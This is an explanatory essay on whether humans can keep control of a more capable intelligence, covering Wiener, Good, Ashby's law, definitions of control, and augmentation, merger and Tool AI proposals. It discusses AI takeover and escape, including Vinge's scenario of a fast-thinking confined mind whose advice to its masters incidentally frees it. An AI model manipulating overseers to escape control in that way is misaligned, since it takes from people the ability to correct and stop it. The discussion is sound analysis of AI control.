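# Whether humans can keep control over a more capable intelligence they build or augment

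## What would it mean to control an intelligence more capable than one's own?

A successor intelligence is a mind, built or augmented by humans, that surpasses present humans at most tasks. It might be a machine, or a person whose abilities have been raised far above the present range by implants, drugs or genetic changes. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have asked for more than seventy years whether humans could keep control over such a mind, and two arguments lead to opposite answers.

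Supporters of augmentation, among them the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, expect humans to stay in control by becoming more capable themselves. Augmentation means raising human abilities through means such as tools, brain implants or genetic change, while humans still make the decisions. People already think with the help of writing, calculators and search engines, choosing the goal while the tool does part of the work. This division of labour might continue even if later tools are more closely connected to the brain and do far more. Machine abilities would then add to human abilities, and no gap would open between the two.

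The opposing argument holds that human thought gets its power from how the brain organises information processing, and that the tissue doing the processing matters little. Engineers can copy that organisation into other materials, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Once technology thinks as well as people do, it can also design, repair and multiply the equipment it runs on. It then no longer needs its makers and has no built-in reason to obey them. Augmenting humans would only postpone the loss of control, because the human part of any partnership would eventually become slower and weaker than the rest.

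### Early statements of the problem

In 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, according to the timeline of early arguments in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), later described how control might fail in practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, so that its makers can always step in and correct it. His evidence was checkers programs that recorded past games and adjusted the weight they gave to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person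 who had programmed it.

Wiener's main worry applies even to machines that are faster than people but no cleverer. Such a machine can finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, and by then criticism is useless. To stop it in time, people need both a way to stop it and the information that it ought to stop. Wiener compared the lack of this information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand up because no signal of their limbs' position reaches the brain. In another example, the owner of an automatic bottle factory goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

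Wiener also thought that the wish for an intelligent servant contradicts itself. A slaveholder wants a slave who is clever enough to help and obedient enough to be safe, but Wiener held that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. His example was a learned Greek slave who steers a duller Roman master, though he cited no record of one and only supposed that it must often have happened. The evidence from checkers is firmer but very narrow, because the program could act only on the board.

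*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), by the British statistician I. J. Good, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good inferred an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The inference depends on two further assumptions, that the machine would use its ability this way and that successive improvements would not become so difficult that the process stalls. Good was also too confident about dates, forecasting that such a machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), which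 ended without one.

Good described the ultraintelligent machine as the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who repeat the sentence often leave out the condition, which a Gizmodo article about Good includes. People could already trust a machine that gave honest and complete instructions for its own control, so Good's condition assumes much of what a theory of control would have to provide.

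### What control requires

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that even writers who discuss the loss of control at length seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. Under this definition, someone who aims to travel faster than light is not in control, because physics rules it out, and neither is someone who aims to win a fair lottery, because no one can do so reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise either, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does.

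The definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it. A thermostat and a heater form a system, and the person who wants the office at 20°C is the entity. Companies and countries can also be entities, as can an AI system if its behaviour is sufficiently directed at goals. Chin and colleagues leave aside whether such an AI system is conscious.

An entity that is in control meets four requirements:

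1. It can set goals, and can change them when they fail or no longer serve their purpose.
2. Its system has a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do and acts, again and again.
3. The system has requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
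4. Where the system has parts with goals of their own, those goals are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

A delivery company illustrates the last of these. It controls deliveries through its drivers, without steering the trucks itself, because their goals during working hours agree well enough with its own. It can ignore goals unrelated to the job, such as a driver's wish to learn the guitar.

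Variety and alignment often conflict. Rules that restrain drivers also remove some of their options when a road is blocked. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system can do from what it will do under its rules, and count only the latter as variety for the purpose of control. The conflict is sharp for a successor intelligence because people would want it for its wide range of responses, and many of the restrictions that make it safer would narrow that range.

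Control over a machine is different from control over humanity's own future. Most of the works that Chin and colleagues reviewed treat loss of control as a failure to constrain an AI system. Their own definition starts with what people want to achieve, and constraining a machine is one means to that. A society that could switch off all its machines, but could not feed itself without them, would control the machines but have little control over its future. People might also steer their future through institutions and machines that nobody commands in detail, as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, courts flooded with evidence fabricated by AI tools become less able to reach sound verdicts.

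Chin and colleagues use the ozone layer to argue that humanity can exercise control even though no central authority sets its goals. Scientists detected that certain chemicals were thinning the layer, governments agreed to ban them and enforced the ban, and the layer began to recover. This was a complete loop of sensing, deciding and acting on a planetary scale. Watson and Brezovec, who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, doubt that complex systems can be controlled at all. They hold that outsiders can only perturb such a system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who observes a system and shapes its conditions so that it reliably goes the right way is in control, if imperfectly.

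A more serious difficulty is that some influence could slowly change what people want. They could still set goals and achieve them, and so seem to satisfy the definition, while pursuing things they would once have rejected. Chin and colleagues class this as a misalignment between a person's present goals and higher values, and they observe that the person experiences the new desire as authentic. This is generally called value drift, a gradual change in wants that the people who began the process would not have approved. People who have undergone it may report that they are fully in control.

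### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The idea of requisite variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and cyberneticist, who gave it mathematical form in 1956. Ashby pictured control as a game played on a table of outcomes. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. A disturbance fixes the row, then the regulator sees the row and chooses a column. Its task is to limit the outcomes to as few as possible, ideally to the single desired one.

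Variety is the number of distinct possibilities, usually on a logarithmic scale, so that 16 possibilities make 4 bits. In the notation of Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, the law is

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in the outcomes. K is the variety that passive protection, such as a tortoise's shell, absorbs without any response. Beyond what passive protection absorbs, only more variety in the responses can reduce the variety in the outcomes.

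Suppose that a vehicle can drift off its line by any whole number of metres from 0 to 15, which makes 16 possible disturbances. The driver has four responses, which move the vehicle back by 0, 4, 8 or 12 metres, and there is no passive protection. The best possible driver ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres off the line, and no driver can reduce these four outcomes to three. In bits, the disturbances account for 4 and the responses remove 2, which leaves 2 for the outcomes. Any single response moves different drifts to different final positions, so it can bring at most one drift to a given position. Four responses can therefore bring at most four drifts to the same position, and 16 drifts need at least four final positions.

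The proof requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, meaning that if the regulator always gives the same response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. Ashby showed that if an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum falls by log₂ k bits. An off switch is the extreme case. Cutting a machine's power halts it whichever of 16 things it is doing, so one response guarantees one outcome.

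The law also leaves out how bad the outcomes are. If the driver's four responses were 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres, the minimum number of outcomes would still be four, but the vehicle could end up 12 metres off the line. A party with few responses may care less about how many outcomes remain than about whether any is disastrous.

Writers disagree about the status of Ashby's law of requisite variety. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls it a limited tautology and argues that people who take it for an empirical truth ignore many cases that contradict it. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Ashby would have agreed with part of Dewhurst's argument, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and concerns possible arrangements in a rectangular table. The law is secure as a theorem, but whether a real contest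 between people and a machine resembles the table is an empirical question, and the off switch shows how much can depend on the answer.

Recent writers on AI still use Ashby's law of requisite variety. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, states that complete control requires a regulator with at least as much variety as the system it regulates. A weaker party may not need complete control, since someone with only an off switch has very little variety but can still halt the machine. Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, apply the law to people who supervise capable systems. They measure the variety of a system's behaviour as log₂(1 + MS), where M is the range of its tasks and S, between 0 and 1, is the share of that range it has mastered. A system that has fully mastered 15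 tasks has 4 bits of variety, so its supervisors must be able to distinguish at least 16 kinds of behaviour. Greater mastery makes supervision harder, up to a limit that depends only on the range of tasks. The model is conceptual, and it suits a system whose makers can fix that range. If a successor intelligence found new things to do, M would rise beyond the range its makers had set.

### Regulation in stages

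Ashby argued in 1956 that regulation can be amplified, so a simple controller need not fail against a complex system. Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator cannot directly magnify its own variety, but it can select or build a second regulator whose capacity may exceed its own.

Ashby suggested that intellectual power could be amplified just as physical power can. In one of his examples, a laboratory water bath needs correcting 100 times a day, and each correction is a choice between warming and cooling, which comes to 36,500 bits a year. If the owner can make a thermostat by choices that amount to 1,000 bits, the thermostat supplies about 36 times as much regulation in a year as went into making it. In another example, twenty workers cannot hold 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature and humidity by adjusting the controls themselves, but they may succeed if they become mechanics and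 look after machines that do the adjusting. The extra regulation comes from the design of the machines, which someone else supplied, and from the air in each room, which acts on the machine directly. Ashby found the same arrangement in mammals, whose genes specify a brain that learns. The adult brain regulates far better than anything the genes could have specified in detail. He asked whether people might likewise form a regulator of much more than human capacity to deal with the ills of society.

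Amplification removes the objection that it is mathematically impossible for a less capable party to govern a more capable one, but the less capable party must still select well. The mechanics must tell a sound air conditioner from a faulty one, and an air conditioner has no aims that might conflict with theirs. Ashby assumed that the goal comes from outside the regulator. With a successor intelligence, people would have to judge its goals as well as its performance. In Ashby's smallest example, a person with an unsteady electricity supply picks the stabiliser from a catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer. Choosing one of the three items takes only about 1.6 bits, as long as the catalogue describes them truthfully.

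### What "more capable" means

One mind can be more capable than another in speed, breadth, quality or number, and each affects control differently. A faster machine leaves people less time to notice and correct what it does, as Norbert Wiener saw. I. J. Good thought that computers might gain a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse rate. If thought sped up by the same factor, which does not follow, a machine could do more than eleven days of human thinking in one second.

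Breadth is the range of things a mind can do. A program that is superhuman only at chess doesn't threaten human control of anything outside the game, but a broader program has more kinds of behaviour for a supervisor to tell apart. Quality is the ability to find answers that people would not find in any amount of time. A person may be unable to judge whether such a mind's plan is good, even when all of it is written down. Number matters because running more copies of a program costs only the hardware. Enough copies could overwhelm human supervisors even if each copy were no cleverer than they are.

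Building a successor and augmenting a human also raise different problems. Builders must supply a machine's goals and may get them wrong, but they can test the machine, compare versions of it and, at least early on, switch it off. An augmented person starts out with human goals and attachments, but nobody can restore that person to an earlier version, and in most societies law and morality forbid treating people as equipment. Augmentation also complicates the question of who is in control, because an enhanced minority would itself be a successor intelligence to everyone else. New abilities may also change the person who receives them. Chin and colleagues note that people who become wealthy can afford more of what they wanted before and also begin to want other things. Augmented people may likewise end up with different aims from those they had when they agreed to the change.

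### Four ways to keep control

A less capable party might keep control over a more capable one by having greater power. In a 1951 passage that Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing supposes that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he expects people would still feel greatly humbled. This kind of power needs little variety, but it needs good information, because the holder has to recognise the strategic moment. It also loses much of its value if the holder depends on the machine running.

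The weaker party may also have control because the more capable party depends on it. If the more capable party needs electricity, spare parts, money or legal standing that only the weaker party can provide, the weaker party can withhold them. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler based a conjecture about machines and people on this kind of dependence. This control lasts until the more capable party finds a substitute, and it weakens if the weaker party comes to depend on the other as well.

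The more capable party may also have motives that favour the weaker one. Wiener's warning about purposes and Good's condition about docility both concern motives, and Muehlhauser traces Good's call for machines with goals friendly to humans to 1959. The Oxford Martin School (2014), introducing a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compared humans under a superintelligence with the many animal species whose fate now depends more on people than on themselves. Bostrom sees one advantage for humans, who make the first move and could shape the machine's starting conditions. But kind motives would not be enough for control in Chin and colleagues' sense. A machine that looked after people as owners look after pets would leave them unable to change their goals and have the change count. For humans to have that control, the machine would have to want their decisions to prevail, even those it thought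 mistaken.

Finally, the weaker party might become the more capable one, as advocates of augmentation propose. Humans who matched the machines would not need to outwit them, bargain with them or rely on their goodwill. But they would have to match the machines in number as well as in speed, breadth and quality, and an enhanced person cannot run in thousands of copies at once, as a program can.

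## Why might augmentation let humans keep control?

The idea that humans could stay in control by improving their own abilities comes in four versions, and its defenders often shift between them. In the parity version, enhanced humans keep pace with machines. In the merger version, humans become part of the successor, so no outside party remains to take control from them. In the preparation version, moderately enhanced people never match a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the best human minds at nearly everything), but they work out how to give one safe aims before anyone builds it. In the tools-only version, people build machines that extend human abilities and do not build general-purpose machines that act on their own.

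Evidence for one form of augmentation may offer little support for another. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which lets him move a cursor by thinking about it. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance treats this as a possible first step towards fusing humans with machines. The implant shows that a brain can send commands straight to a computer. But most people can already move a cursor by hand, so it is weak evidence that humans could keep up with machines.

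### Partnership as an interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other as the fig tree and its pollinating insect do. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae live and feed inside the fig. Licklider contrasted this with older machines, which only extended an operator's arm or eye, and with some newer automated systems, whose operators mostly did whatever engineers had failed to automate.

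In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that he understood as soon as he saw them, and several more converting six experimental results to a common measure, after which he could compare them in seconds. He was his only subject, and he hoped he was not typical. He proposed a partnership in which computers would take over this clerical work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no program covered.

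Licklider's figure also implies a limit on how much a computer could speed up his work. If it did all the clerical work instantly, he could get through about 6.7 times as much (1/0.15). A faster computer couldn't improve on that while he still did the other 15 per cent himself.

Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last, so his paper gives little support to the idea that it would keep humans in control for good. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. By that estimate, there were about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. In *Licklider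 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) also interprets the paper to mean that augmentation may be a temporary stage before full automation.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, focused on the individual. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he looked for ways technology could directly help a person understand and solve complex problems. In a version published the following year, he counted both faster and better comprehension as augmentation. He also observed that a person can affect the world only through limited motor channels, and that what passes out through them depends on what comes in through limited senses. This bottleneck still matters in debates about brain implants.

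Vernor Vinge is often counted among the supporters of augmentation, but he was more doubtful than that suggests. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that become intelligent by themselves
- large networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

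Humans take part in all of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence except pure AI. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it a much easier road than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His suggestions included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and decision software that takes guidance from its users as well as advising them.

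Vinge hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he admitted that he had not. One reviewer of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Humans also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human. He still recommended amplification because it might give people more options.

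### Keeping pace with machines

The argument for parity has three premises:

1. People can keep control of machines if their own abilities are about as great.
2. Any ability that engineers can give a machine, they can also give a person.
3. They can give it to people about as soon as to machines.

Therefore, people who keep enhancing themselves can keep control.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to think that people can gain any ability a machine can have. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that another can, given enough time and memory, so one computer can surpass another only in speed and memory. Deutsch argues that people are universal in a similar way. He calls them universal explainers, able in principle to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. He considers the belief that some of the world must remain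 beyond human understanding, whatever aids people use, no better than belief in the supernatural. An intelligent machine would be another universal explainer, so it could exceed people only in speed and memory. People can add both to themselves, as they already do with writing and computers.

If Deutsch is right, no machine could be qualitatively superior to people. Vinge thought one could be. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of canine life would produce a single human insight. A successor might be as far above people as people are above dogs, and then no amount of extra speed would help people. Deutsch can reply that humans create explanations and dogs do not, and that there is no further threshold above this one. The dog example does not show that another threshold exists, but the comparison with the supernatural does not rule one out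 either, because the world could be fully explicable and still contain explanations too large for any human mind to work through.

A difference in speed and memory alone may be enough for people to lose control. Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could devise helpful advice that would incidentally set them free. A prisoner who thought only a thousand times faster would still have about eleven months to think during one eight-hour shift. Vinge assumed that the masters act on some of the advice. Masters who ignored all of it would be safer, but would gain nothing from the prisoner.

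Speed depends on method as well as hardware. Two programs on the same computer can both alphabetize a million names. One that inserts the names into a list one at a time makes about 250 billion comparisons on average, while one that repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones makes about 20 million, or roughly 12,500 times fewer. Deutsch could answer that people can learn the better method once someone finds it, but learning it would take time, which a machine could spend looking for the next improvement.

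It is also unclear whether people can speed up their own thinking as Deutsch's argument requires. They can hand part of it to a computer, but the part they keep then limits the speed of the whole, as Licklider's figures show. To go beyond that limit, engineers would have to speed up the brain itself, or people would have to hand over judgment and goal-setting too, which would mean giving up the role that put them in control.

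Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will cause human extinction, dispute the premise that augmentation could arrive in time. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare augmenting humans to engineers in 1908 trying to turn horses into cyborgs that could race the Model T. They say a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody could have built one before the racing car, or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years.

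They also doubt that a direct link to the brain would help as much as people imagine. Screens already deliver information to the brain, and the visual system is good at taking in words. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding how the brain stores these. If scientists began to work this out, AI researchers might use the partial results before biologists could. Keyboards and steering wheels are similarly hard to beat for output. Even if a person could one day absorb experiences from the internet and run ten computers by thought, an AI might do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

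Vinge thought that a brain-computer link carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a link to the optic nerve might carry about a million. The faster link would need an enormous web of electrodes, placed with extreme precision. Adding it to the brain's existing paths, instead of taking one over, would be harder still, so Vinge suggested animal experiments in which the link is present while the embryo's brain develops. If humans also needed the link that early, each enhanced adult would take about twenty years to produce, and engineers would replace the machines many times in that period.

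The horse analogy partly begs the question, since it assumes that living things are harder to improve than machines are to build, and Vinge expected the opposite. So far events have favoured Yudkowsky and Soares. The physicist Anthony Aguirre reported in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that general-purpose AI systems already matched typical humans across a wide variety of tasks. No form of human enhancement has advanced at a comparable rate. Parity therefore depends most on keeping the two rates of improvement close, which is also its weakest point.

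### Becoming part of the successor

Supporters of merger hope to avoid the race by joining the other side. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Machines that surpass people and stay separate from them will replace people or come into conflict with them.
2. People can join with machines so closely that the two act as one.
3. Every party powerful enough to matter joins in.
4. Human wishes still count in what the joined system does.

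Therefore, no outside party remains to which humans could lose control.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an early version of this argument in *The Merge* in 2017. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another. He called a merge, which could be anything from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he thought, humanity might bring about digital intelligence and then fade away. *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expresses a similar doubt that humans can keep their collective grasp on the world without an accelerated fusion with machines.

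The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted a "singularity" in which technology lets humans go beyond their biology. In September 2026 he joined Subsense, a startup developing a brain-computer link made of nanoparticles that users would inhale through the nose. He said at the announcement that the long-term aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain (Fortune, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026).

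At the TED conference in 2026, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix used the history of life to argue for merging with AI. According to Recall's summary of the talk, *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), he said that bacteria that produced oxygen caused a mass extinction about two billion years ago, and that some cells responded by merging into the ancestors of today's complex cells. Molecules had formed cells in a similar way, and cells went on to form bodies, and individuals societies. Phoenix argued that an AI that stays separate will become smarter, faster and cheaper until it replaces people, so people should merge with it, or "eat the AI", a phrase TED quotes in its description of him in *Why humans should merge with AI*. He thinks this process has already begun, as computers move from separate buildings to pockets, wrists and faces.

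Both men describe the merge in ways that conflict with keeping control. Altman wrote that phones "control us" as evidence that the merge had begun, and admitted finding it very hard to resist doing what algorithms pushed him to do. According to a Politico report on Phoenix's talk, quoted by SoylentNews, Phoenix expects people to refuse a brain chip at first and then give in because colleagues who have one will be hard to compete with. Someone who accepts an implant to avoid losing a job has achieved somebody else's goal, and so doesn't have control in Chin and colleagues' sense.

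Susan Schneider, who directs a centre on AI and the mind at Florida Atlantic University, calls the reasoning "very twisted" in the same report. She wants developers to build AI in ways that protect privacy and help people to flourish. Her objection bears on the choice between merging with machines and being replaced by them, which people have to make only if someone builds separate machines that surpass them.

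The case for merger depends most on nobody powerful remaining unmerged. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, a critical essay in The Nation, Torres (2026) asks who would own the computers that hold digital minds, and predicts that rich technologists would keep everyone else out. Torres would also class people who copied their minds into computers as a new species, because they would differ so much from biological humans. The claim about the technologists' motives is conjecture. But even if everyone were welcome, cost, fear and religious objections could leave many people unmerged, and those people would still face a successor intelligence.

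Machines can also stay unmerged, which is more damaging to the case for merger. A company that links some machines to people can also build others with no human part, and those would be faster wherever the human part slows the merged ones down. Merged people would then have to keep pace with unmerged machines, and the argument for merger would become the argument for parity again. Vinge raised the further question of whether a merged person is still the one in control when he asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have for the person it began as.

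### Enhancing people before anyone builds a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares reject parity but still favour human enhancement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they propose it as a way to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system reliably want what its makers intend. Their argument has this structure:

1. The alignment problem is soluble, but too hard for present researchers.
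2. People somewhat more intelligent than the best scientists so far could solve it, and could tell whether they had.
3. Such people would keep ordinary human motives.
4. Nobody builds a superintelligence until they have finished.

Therefore, the first superintelligence could be one whose aims are safe for humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares base the second premise on a comparison between present researchers and alchemists, who reliably believed that they understood how to make gold when they did not. People usually survive such mistakes, but the first failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. They think that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. They also think that asking an AI to solve the problem instead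 would fail, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and people could not check its answer.

The example of alchemy also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy despite his great intelligence, patience and rigour. They can reply that they mean people beyond even Newton's level. But nobody has ever observed such people, and the best scientists alive today still become attached to pet theories, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out.

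Their argument about motives is stronger. Modestly enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI trained to sound human might be very different underneath. They admit that a small enhanced group might seize control for itself. To reduce this risk, they propose choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in an institution with well-designed incentives.

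Under the preparation argument, humans need less ability than they would for parity with the superintelligence. As in Ashby's regulation by stages, the weaker party mainly has to select well. Before the superintelligence runs, enhanced researchers would have to design it well, or at least tell a sound design from a faulty one, but they would not have to match it in speed or number.

The argument depends most on having time. Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan cannot run alongside AI development. It would need many enhanced researchers and years or decades of work, so governments would first have to shut down the frontier AI companies. Vinge argued that such a ban would fail even if every government feared the outcome, because the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. If he was right, the enhanced researchers would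 never have time to finish. But even if governments could hold back AI for decades, humans would keep control mainly because of the ban, at least until the researchers had a solution.

### Technologies as an envelope around humans

Sharov and Gordon (2013) argue in *Life Before Earth* that people should not fear new technologies, because each one is an emergence, meaning the appearance of something new in kind, and emergences are the norm in the evolution of life. The paper estimates how fast the complexity of living things has grown, and concludes from the trend that life began before the Earth did. It also compares human technologies with the molecular machines inside a cell. DNA can do nothing without other molecules to copy it, read it and build proteins from it, and it carries the instructions for making those molecules. Sharov and Gordon call these molecules a functional envelope around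 DNA, and in their view technologies form the same kind of envelope around human society.

They also argue, on practical grounds, that humans control the resources machines need and would not let machines take over, and that machines pose no danger to humanity until those machines can fully reproduce themselves. In 2013 the only artificial agents that reproduced were computer viruses, which can do serious damage but cannot displace people.

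Sharov and Gordon also warned against judging civilisation by its fastest technology. Computing and DNA sequencing had been doubling in power about once a year, but the number of scientific publications doubled only about every 15 years and the number of patents about every 25. From such figures they estimated that civilisation as a whole had a doubling time of around 20 years. They saw no sign that intelligent machines would replace humans, and expected human minds and technology to become more closely integrated. They thought genetic engineering and growth factors might even produce enhanced humans before machines of equal intelligence arrived.

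Their forecasts for computing have not held up. They wrote that further progress would be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades, but twelve years later Aguirre described general-purpose systems that matched human experts in some fields. Slow average progress across technologies also offers little protection if AI is the exception.

The analogy has a deeper problem, found elsewhere in the same paper. Sharov and Gordon explain that as animals evolved more complex minds, the genome shifted from directly controlling functions to creating good conditions for a mind to develop, and the mind then managed those functions during life. So in their own example, part of the envelope took over much of the control from the genome it surrounded. Such changes are normal in evolution, but that does not show they are safe for whatever was in control before.

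### Building only tools

Sharov and Gordon expect technology to remain an envelope by default. Aguirre thinks that it will do so only if governments insist. His argument runs:

1. AI threatens human control mainly when one system combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.
2. Systems that lack at least one of the three can give people almost everything they want from AI.
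3. Governments can prevent anyone from building the full combination.

Therefore, people can have most of the benefits and keep control.

Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI. A bidding program for auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is capable but narrow. A general and intelligent system could be allowed if it only answered questions and could do very little on its own. Engineers could also build larger systems from limited parts, so that people can follow what passes between them. Tools can still do harm, and Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. If a tool has any autonomy, he wants its makers to quantify the probability of failure and justify the figure.

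Aguirre has some evidence that narrow systems can be powerful. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. He accepts that some cures would arrive later without more general machines. But people can wait and still have the benefits once someone finds a safe way to get them, whereas they may lose everything if they rush.

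To prevent the dangerous combination, he would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and the running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second, with both limits open to revision. He would also hold developers liable for any harm caused by systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, even without proof of fault.

Aguirre's plan would make permanent, or at least prolong, the division of labour that Licklider expected to be temporary. It depends most on AI systems remaining tools. The main difficulty, which Aguirre acknowledges, is that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, so it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Users would also have a motive to make it autonomous, because human decision-making limits the speed of the whole system, and a rival could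 work faster by taking people out of the decisions. Vinge expected competition to lead people to abandon any safety rule strict enough to work, because a machine that followed the rule would be visibly less able than one that didn't.

Calling an AI system a "tool" does little to establish whether people will control it, as OpenAI's public language shows. In May 2026, Altman wrote that the company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and Torres set this beside Altman's earlier writing on merging with machines. By Aguirre's standard, whether a system can pursue broad goals without a person making the decisions matters more than what it is called.

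Aguirre argues that competition does not always win, since governments have already set limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. The last example is awkward for anyone who wants to combine his plan with that of Yudkowsky and Soares, because the combination would require looser limits on altering humans and tighter ones on machines. Aguirre also thinks that limits on computing are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He concedes that caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and may matter less as algorithms improve. In that case, the plan would mainly provide time to learn whether anyone can build a general machine that stays under control.

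## How much can people be augmented so far?

People can keep pace with machines only if their abilities rise about as fast. Researchers have measured the effects of three kinds of augmentation: brain-computer interfaces, genetic selection of embryos, and AI tools. Only AI tools have changed what large numbers of healthy adults can get done, but they are also the easiest of the three for a machine to use without a person.

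### What brain implants can read and write

A brain-computer interface measures brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. To fit Neuralink's first implant in 2024, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Noland Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which directs movement. Vance describes how the electrodes lie against the neurons and pick up their electrical signals. Software uses these signals to infer the intended movement.

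By Neuralink's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Several participants have reached that range with the company's implant, and one passed 10 bits per second in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after the operation, but after Neuralink made changes, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that outside the company, a person with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute with the BrainGate implant and got 1.6 per cent of the words wrong.

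These are large gains for people who cannot move their hands, and they bring the best users roughly level with a healthy person at an ordinary computer. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reported in October that only about a hundred people in the world had received an implanted interface in clinical trials. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to start a pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the implant remains investigational and that the company has not said when the trial will end.

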